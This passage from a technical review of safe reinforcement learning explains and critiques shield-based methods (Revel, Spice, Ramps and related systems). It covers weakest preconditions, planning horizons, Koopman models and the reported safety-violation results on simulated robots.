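Shah thinks the main challenge in applying formal verification to AI alignment is that people often cannot say exactly what counts as safe. Shah suggests that Revel's changing invariants could help, because people could approve additional states over time instead of defining safety completely at the start. This would extend the method to vaguer requirements, but the guarantee would depend on human judgement about each addition.

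Revel's main practical limitation is still that it needs a model of the environment. The 2024 comparison did not test Revel on any of the eight problems with moving obstacles, such as a rotating wall with a gap in it, because a worst-case model of them would have been difficult to write. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe a tool that connects shields to standard learning software, but users still have to specify a model. Anderson acknowledges in the dissertation that Revel can't be used where no such model is available.

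## Spice and Ramps: safe exploration with a learned model

Spice learns a model from the agent's experience instead of using a hand-built one, as Revel does. Because a learned model can be wrong, Spice replaces Revel's worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) describe the system in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, which they presented at a conference in 2023.

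Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy in the real environment for ten episodes and record every state, action and next state.
2. Fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Improve the neural policy in 70 simulated episodes inside the model, where crashes do no harm.
4. Build a shield from the model, and return to step 1 with the shield checking every action.

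The first ten episodes run without a shield because there is no model to build one from. The policy is random at that point, so this could be the most dangerous part of training on a real robot. Anderson and colleagues exclude the first policy from their definition of safe exploration. They suggest that a user could supply a cautious initial model to shield these episodes, though that would require some of the work that Spice is meant to avoid.

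### Working backwards from a safe future

The shield relies on weakest preconditions, an idea that Edsger Dijkstra developed for reasoning about programs. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition that, if it holds now, ensures a required condition later. If a program adds 1 to x and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. The condition x > 5 would also ensure a positive result, but it needlessly rules out good inputs. Spice treats the environment model as the program.

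When the network proposes an action, the shield first replaces the model with a linear approximation that is accurate near the current state *s* and the proposed action *a*:

s′ = As + Ba + c + Δ.

Here A and B are matrices, c is a constant vector, and Δ is an unknown error whose components all lie between −ε and ε. The shield requires the next H states to all be safe, where H is the horizon. Starting from the last state, it substitutes the linear formula for each future state in turn, always assuming the worst possible error. This leaves linear constraints on the next H actions. The shield then computes a sequence of actions that meets these constraints and whose first action is as close as possible to the network's proposal. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. The agent takes only the first action, and the shield repeats the calculation at the next step.

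Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must not exceed a speed of 1. Its speed changes according to v′ = v + 0.1a + e, where the error e is between −0.01 and 0.01. The car is travelling at 0.9, the horizon is two steps and the network proposes a₀ = 1. In the worst case, the two speed requirements become

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1,

which simplify to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. The paper gives 0.8 as the nearest safe action, but that is correct only if the second action cannot be negative. If the car can brake, it can accelerate at 0.9 and then slow down at 0.1, so the shield should return 0.9.

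Obstacles make the calculation harder. A robot is safe if it is to the left of, to the right of, above or below a rectangular obstacle. Over five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of these positions. Spice considers only the four in which the robot stays on the same side throughout, and solves one quadratic program for each. This rules out some safe plans, but the regions overlap at the corners, so the robot can still get around the obstacle.

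### The guarantee

Let δ_M be the highest probability, at any one step, that the model's prediction misses the true next state by more than ε. Anderson and colleagues prove that, for any *i* within the horizon, the state after *i* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ_M)^i. The proof assumes that the linear approximation covers all the model's predictions for states reachable within the horizon. It also assumes that the constraints have a solution at every step, which is not always true in practice.

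The paper also includes a formula for how accurate the model must be, and this formula is wrong. To keep the probability of failure below δ over a horizon H, it asks for

δ_M < 1 − (1 − δ)/exp(H − 1).

With δ = 0.05 and H = 5, this would accept a model that is wrong 98% of the time. The theorem itself gives a limit of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/(H−1)), or about 1.3%. The mistake does not affect the theorem, but even the correct limit is weak over longer periods. If a model with a 1.3% error rate controlled a 200-step episode, the same reasoning would guarantee only an 8% probability of safety at the end.

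### How far ahead to look

A shield with a short horizon can approve an action that makes a crash unavoidable. Suppose a car's distance travelled and speed follow x′ = x + 0.1v and v′ = v + 0.1a, and its hardest braking is a = −1. From a speed of 1, the car needs ten steps and 0.55 units of distance to stop. A one-step check detects the obstacle only when it is 0.1 away. By then no action can prevent a crash, because braking changes the speed first and the position a step later.

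Spice's five-step horizon would also be too short for this car. With the obstacle 0.5 away, the car travels 0.4 in five steps of full braking, so the check finds a safe plan. But the car is still moving at 0.5 and needs another 0.15 to stop, with only 0.1 left. Revel avoids this problem because an inductive invariant covers all future steps.

A longer horizon has its own drawback, because the model's error accumulates with each step. When Anderson and colleagues varied the horizon, violations fell steadily as it grew on one obstacle problem, but very long horizons increased violations on cruise control, the valley problem and a noisy road. The worst-case error was so large that the constraints often had no solution, and Spice then fell back on a simple backup controller that could not always keep the agent safe. Five steps was a compromise that worked reasonably well on most problems.

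### Spice against a learned safety critic

Anderson and colleagues compared Spice with CPO and CSC-MBPO on Revel's ten problems, using nine random seeds for each. CSC-MBPO follows the same training loop as Spice but uses a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to ever lead to an unsafe state. If the critic rejects an action, the policy samples others until one passes. Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues proposed this kind of shield in 2021, but their code was not available, so Anderson and colleagues wrote their own version. Spice and CSC-MBPO differ only in the shield, so comparing them is a good test of whether weakest preconditions help.

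| Problem | CPO | CSC-MBPO | Spice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Obstacle beside the route | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle on the route | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Road, two dimensions | 103 | 64 | 41 |

The table counts safety violations during training. No method had any on the other two problems, both one-dimensional roads.

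The paper reports that Spice reduced violations by 89% compared with CPO and by 73% compared with CSC-MBPO. These figures come from geometric means over the eight problems in the table, and the first two problems affect them heavily. Over the other six, CPO had about 2.8 times as many violations as Spice, and CSC-MBPO only about 1.09 times as many. Spice nearly eliminated violations on the first two problems but was hardly better than CSC-MBPO's safety critic on the rest. The critic did better on three of those six, perhaps because it estimates long-term danger while Spice looks only five steps ahead. Anderson and colleagues also blame the error in the linear approximation.

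These counts are not comparable with those in the Revel paper. CPO had no violations on the one-dimensional noisy road here, but averaged 8,526 in the Revel paper.

Spice earned about as much reward as CSC-MBPO, and in most cases nearly as much as CPO.

### An independent test

Wang and Zhu (2024), of Rutgers University, compared Spice with their system, VELM, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*. Like Spice, VELM learns its model, but as explicit equations built from arithmetic, sines and cosines. It finds a simple controller that imitates the neural policy, computes every state that this controller could reach during the task, and proves that all of them are safe according to the model. The shield then keeps the agent within those states.

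Across ten problems, six of them from Spice's own tests, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than Spice. Spice also intervened far more often on most problems. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, Spice's shield overrode 81% of actions, compared with 12% for VELM, but still allowed many more violations. Spice earned substantially less reward than an algorithm with no safety measures, while VELM usually matched it. Wang and Zhu attribute Spice's results to the linear approximation and the five-step horizon, weaknesses that Anderson and colleagues had already identified. However, Wang and Zhu may have tested a different version of Spice, because they describe its model as a neural network, whereas the original implementation fitted piecewise linear functions.

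In the last technical chapter of the dissertation, Anderson had already tried another way to address these weaknesses. Mssc (Model-Based Shielding with Safety Critics) uses neural networks for the model, the safety critic and a backup policy that takes over when the critic rejects an action. It trains the critic and the backup policy inside the learned model, where they can learn from simulated crashes. In preliminary tests on four problems, Mssc had fewer violations than Spice on three: 29 against 64 on the pendulum, 6 against 15 on the noisy two-dimensional road and none against 24 on the other road. In cruise control it had more, with 33 against 18. Nearly all of Mssc's violations came before it had built its first model. However, its safety depends on the critic being accurate, and there is no proof that it is.

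The same chapter reports that Spice failed completely on a more complex robot task. Its model was so inaccurate that the shield could not find a safe action from any starting state.

### Ramps: one linear model for a whole robot

Ramps is designed for robots of that complexity. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, including Anderson and Abhinav Verma, describe it in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (2026). Spice computes a new linear approximation around each state, whereas Ramps learns a single linear model for the whole environment.

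A walking robot does not move linearly, so Ramps can add features to the state to make a linear model fit better. Suppose x′ = 0.9x and y′ = 0.5y + x². The second equation is not linear in x and y, but if we add q = x², then y′ = 0.5y + q and q′ = 0.81q, and the whole system is linear. This is known as a Koopman representation. For most systems, no small set of features makes the system exactly linear, so Ramps trains a neural network to find features that make it approximately linear, and measures the remaining error ε on held-out data.

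The shield uses a control barrier function, h, which measures how far a state is from breaking a safety rule. In the car example, h is the distance to the obstacle. If z is the current state and zⱼ is the state that the model predicts after *j* steps, Ramps requires

h(zⱼ) ≥ λʲh(z) + Eⱼ.

Eⱼ is the largest error that could accumulate over *j* steps. The number λ, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly the agent may use up its safety margin. As in Spice, a quadratic program finds the nearest action that meets the constraints.

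The limit on the margin can make up for a short horizon. Suppose there is no model error and the car needs 0.55 units to stop. With λ = 0.9 and a five-step horizon, the condition forces the car to start braking when the obstacle is still 1.0 away. With λ = 0.5, it lets the car come within about 0.41 at full speed, which is too close to stop. If λ is too high, the constraints may have no solution, and Ambadkar and colleagues found that this harmed both safety and reward.

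Ramps also chooses the longest horizon, up to five steps, for which a solution exists. If no horizon has a solution, a backup policy takes over. Shortening the horizon reduces the need for the backup policy, but the danger that made the longer problem unsolvable remains. In the experiments, Ramps used the backup policy in fewer than 2% of steps.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that if the quadratic program has a solution at every step, the agent stays safe for K steps with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is an upper limit on the chance that the model's error exceeds ε at any one step. The experiments support setting ε at the 99th percentile of the measured errors, which means δ cannot fall below 1% however much data there is, so the bound reaches zero by 100 steps. With 10,000 measurements, their formula gives a δ of about 4.7%, and there is no guarantee after 21 steps. The bound also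 assumes that the measured errors are representative of those the agent will meet, although a learning agent keeps moving into new situations. The main evidence for Ramps is therefore experimental.

### Ramps on simulated robots

The experiments used a pendulum and four simulated robots, the largest a humanoid whose state consists of 348 numbers. Ambadkar and colleagues compared Ramps with Spice and with three methods that learn to limit a penalty for violations (SauteRL, CUP and P3O). Spice's original linear model failed on all four robots, so they also tested Spice with a Koopman model. They trained Ramps with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC.

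| Task | Best of the three cost-based methods | Spice, Koopman | Ramps, linear, PPO | Ramps, Koopman, PPO | Ramps, Koopman, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 91 | 87 | 69 | 53 | 25 |
| Hopper | 620 | 459 | 193 | 172 | 49 |
| Cheetah | 122 | 169 | 7 | 26 | 21 |
| Ant | 1,221 | failed | 162 | 111 | 242 |
| Humanoid | 172 | failed | 137 | 154 | 11 |

The paper's claim of "up to 90%" fewer violations is fair for the best version of Ramps on each robot, but the reduction depends heavily on the learning algorithm. On the humanoid, Ramps with SAC had 94% fewer violations than the best cost-based method, but with PPO and the same kind of model it had only 10% fewer. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this to PPO becoming unstable when a shield changes its actions. The comparison included no SAC versions of the cost-based methods, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on the humanoid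 came from the shield.

The evidence for the new shield is stronger on the pendulum, hopper and cheetah, where Ramps had fewer violations than Spice even when both used Koopman models. The shield had to allow for model error, since violations continued throughout training when Ambadkar and colleagues removed Eⱼ from the condition. Ramps' rewards were competitive with those of the other methods and often higher. The plain linear model was the safest on the cheetah, but its larger error made the shield more cautious and reduced the reward. The shield is fast enough for real-time control, taking 0.4 milliseconds per step on average on the ant.

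A system with a large state can still have a simple safety requirement. In a harder test, Ambadkar and colleagues limited 21 of the humanoid's velocities at once. Ramps had 256 violations and earned a reward of about 5,000, while the cost-based methods had more than 3,000 violations and earned about 500. VELM's advantage over Spice on small problems did not carry over to large ones. On the walking robots, VELM and a safety critic did not train stably, and each had over 1,000 violations within the first 30,000 steps.

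The same team also built Sparkd, which combines Spice's weakest preconditions with a Koopman model (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, *Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics*, 2026). When no fully safe plan exists, Sparkd relaxes the constraints on later steps and requires only the first action to be safe. This makes the shield less likely to get stuck, but in those cases the guarantee covers a single step, which can be too short for a car that needs ten steps to stop. Sparkd had fewer violations than Spice on four of five problems. The exception was car racing, where Spice had none and Sparkd averaged 0.5.

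*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for a robot like the hopper. It combines a learned model with a backup controller and an invariant set that the user supplies in advance. Once the model is well calibrated, the theory gives at least a 90% chance that a hopping robot won't fall during a 1,000-step episode, and in tests it never fell. But the shield intervened at every step, and the robot earned the full reward for staying upright and nothing for moving forward.
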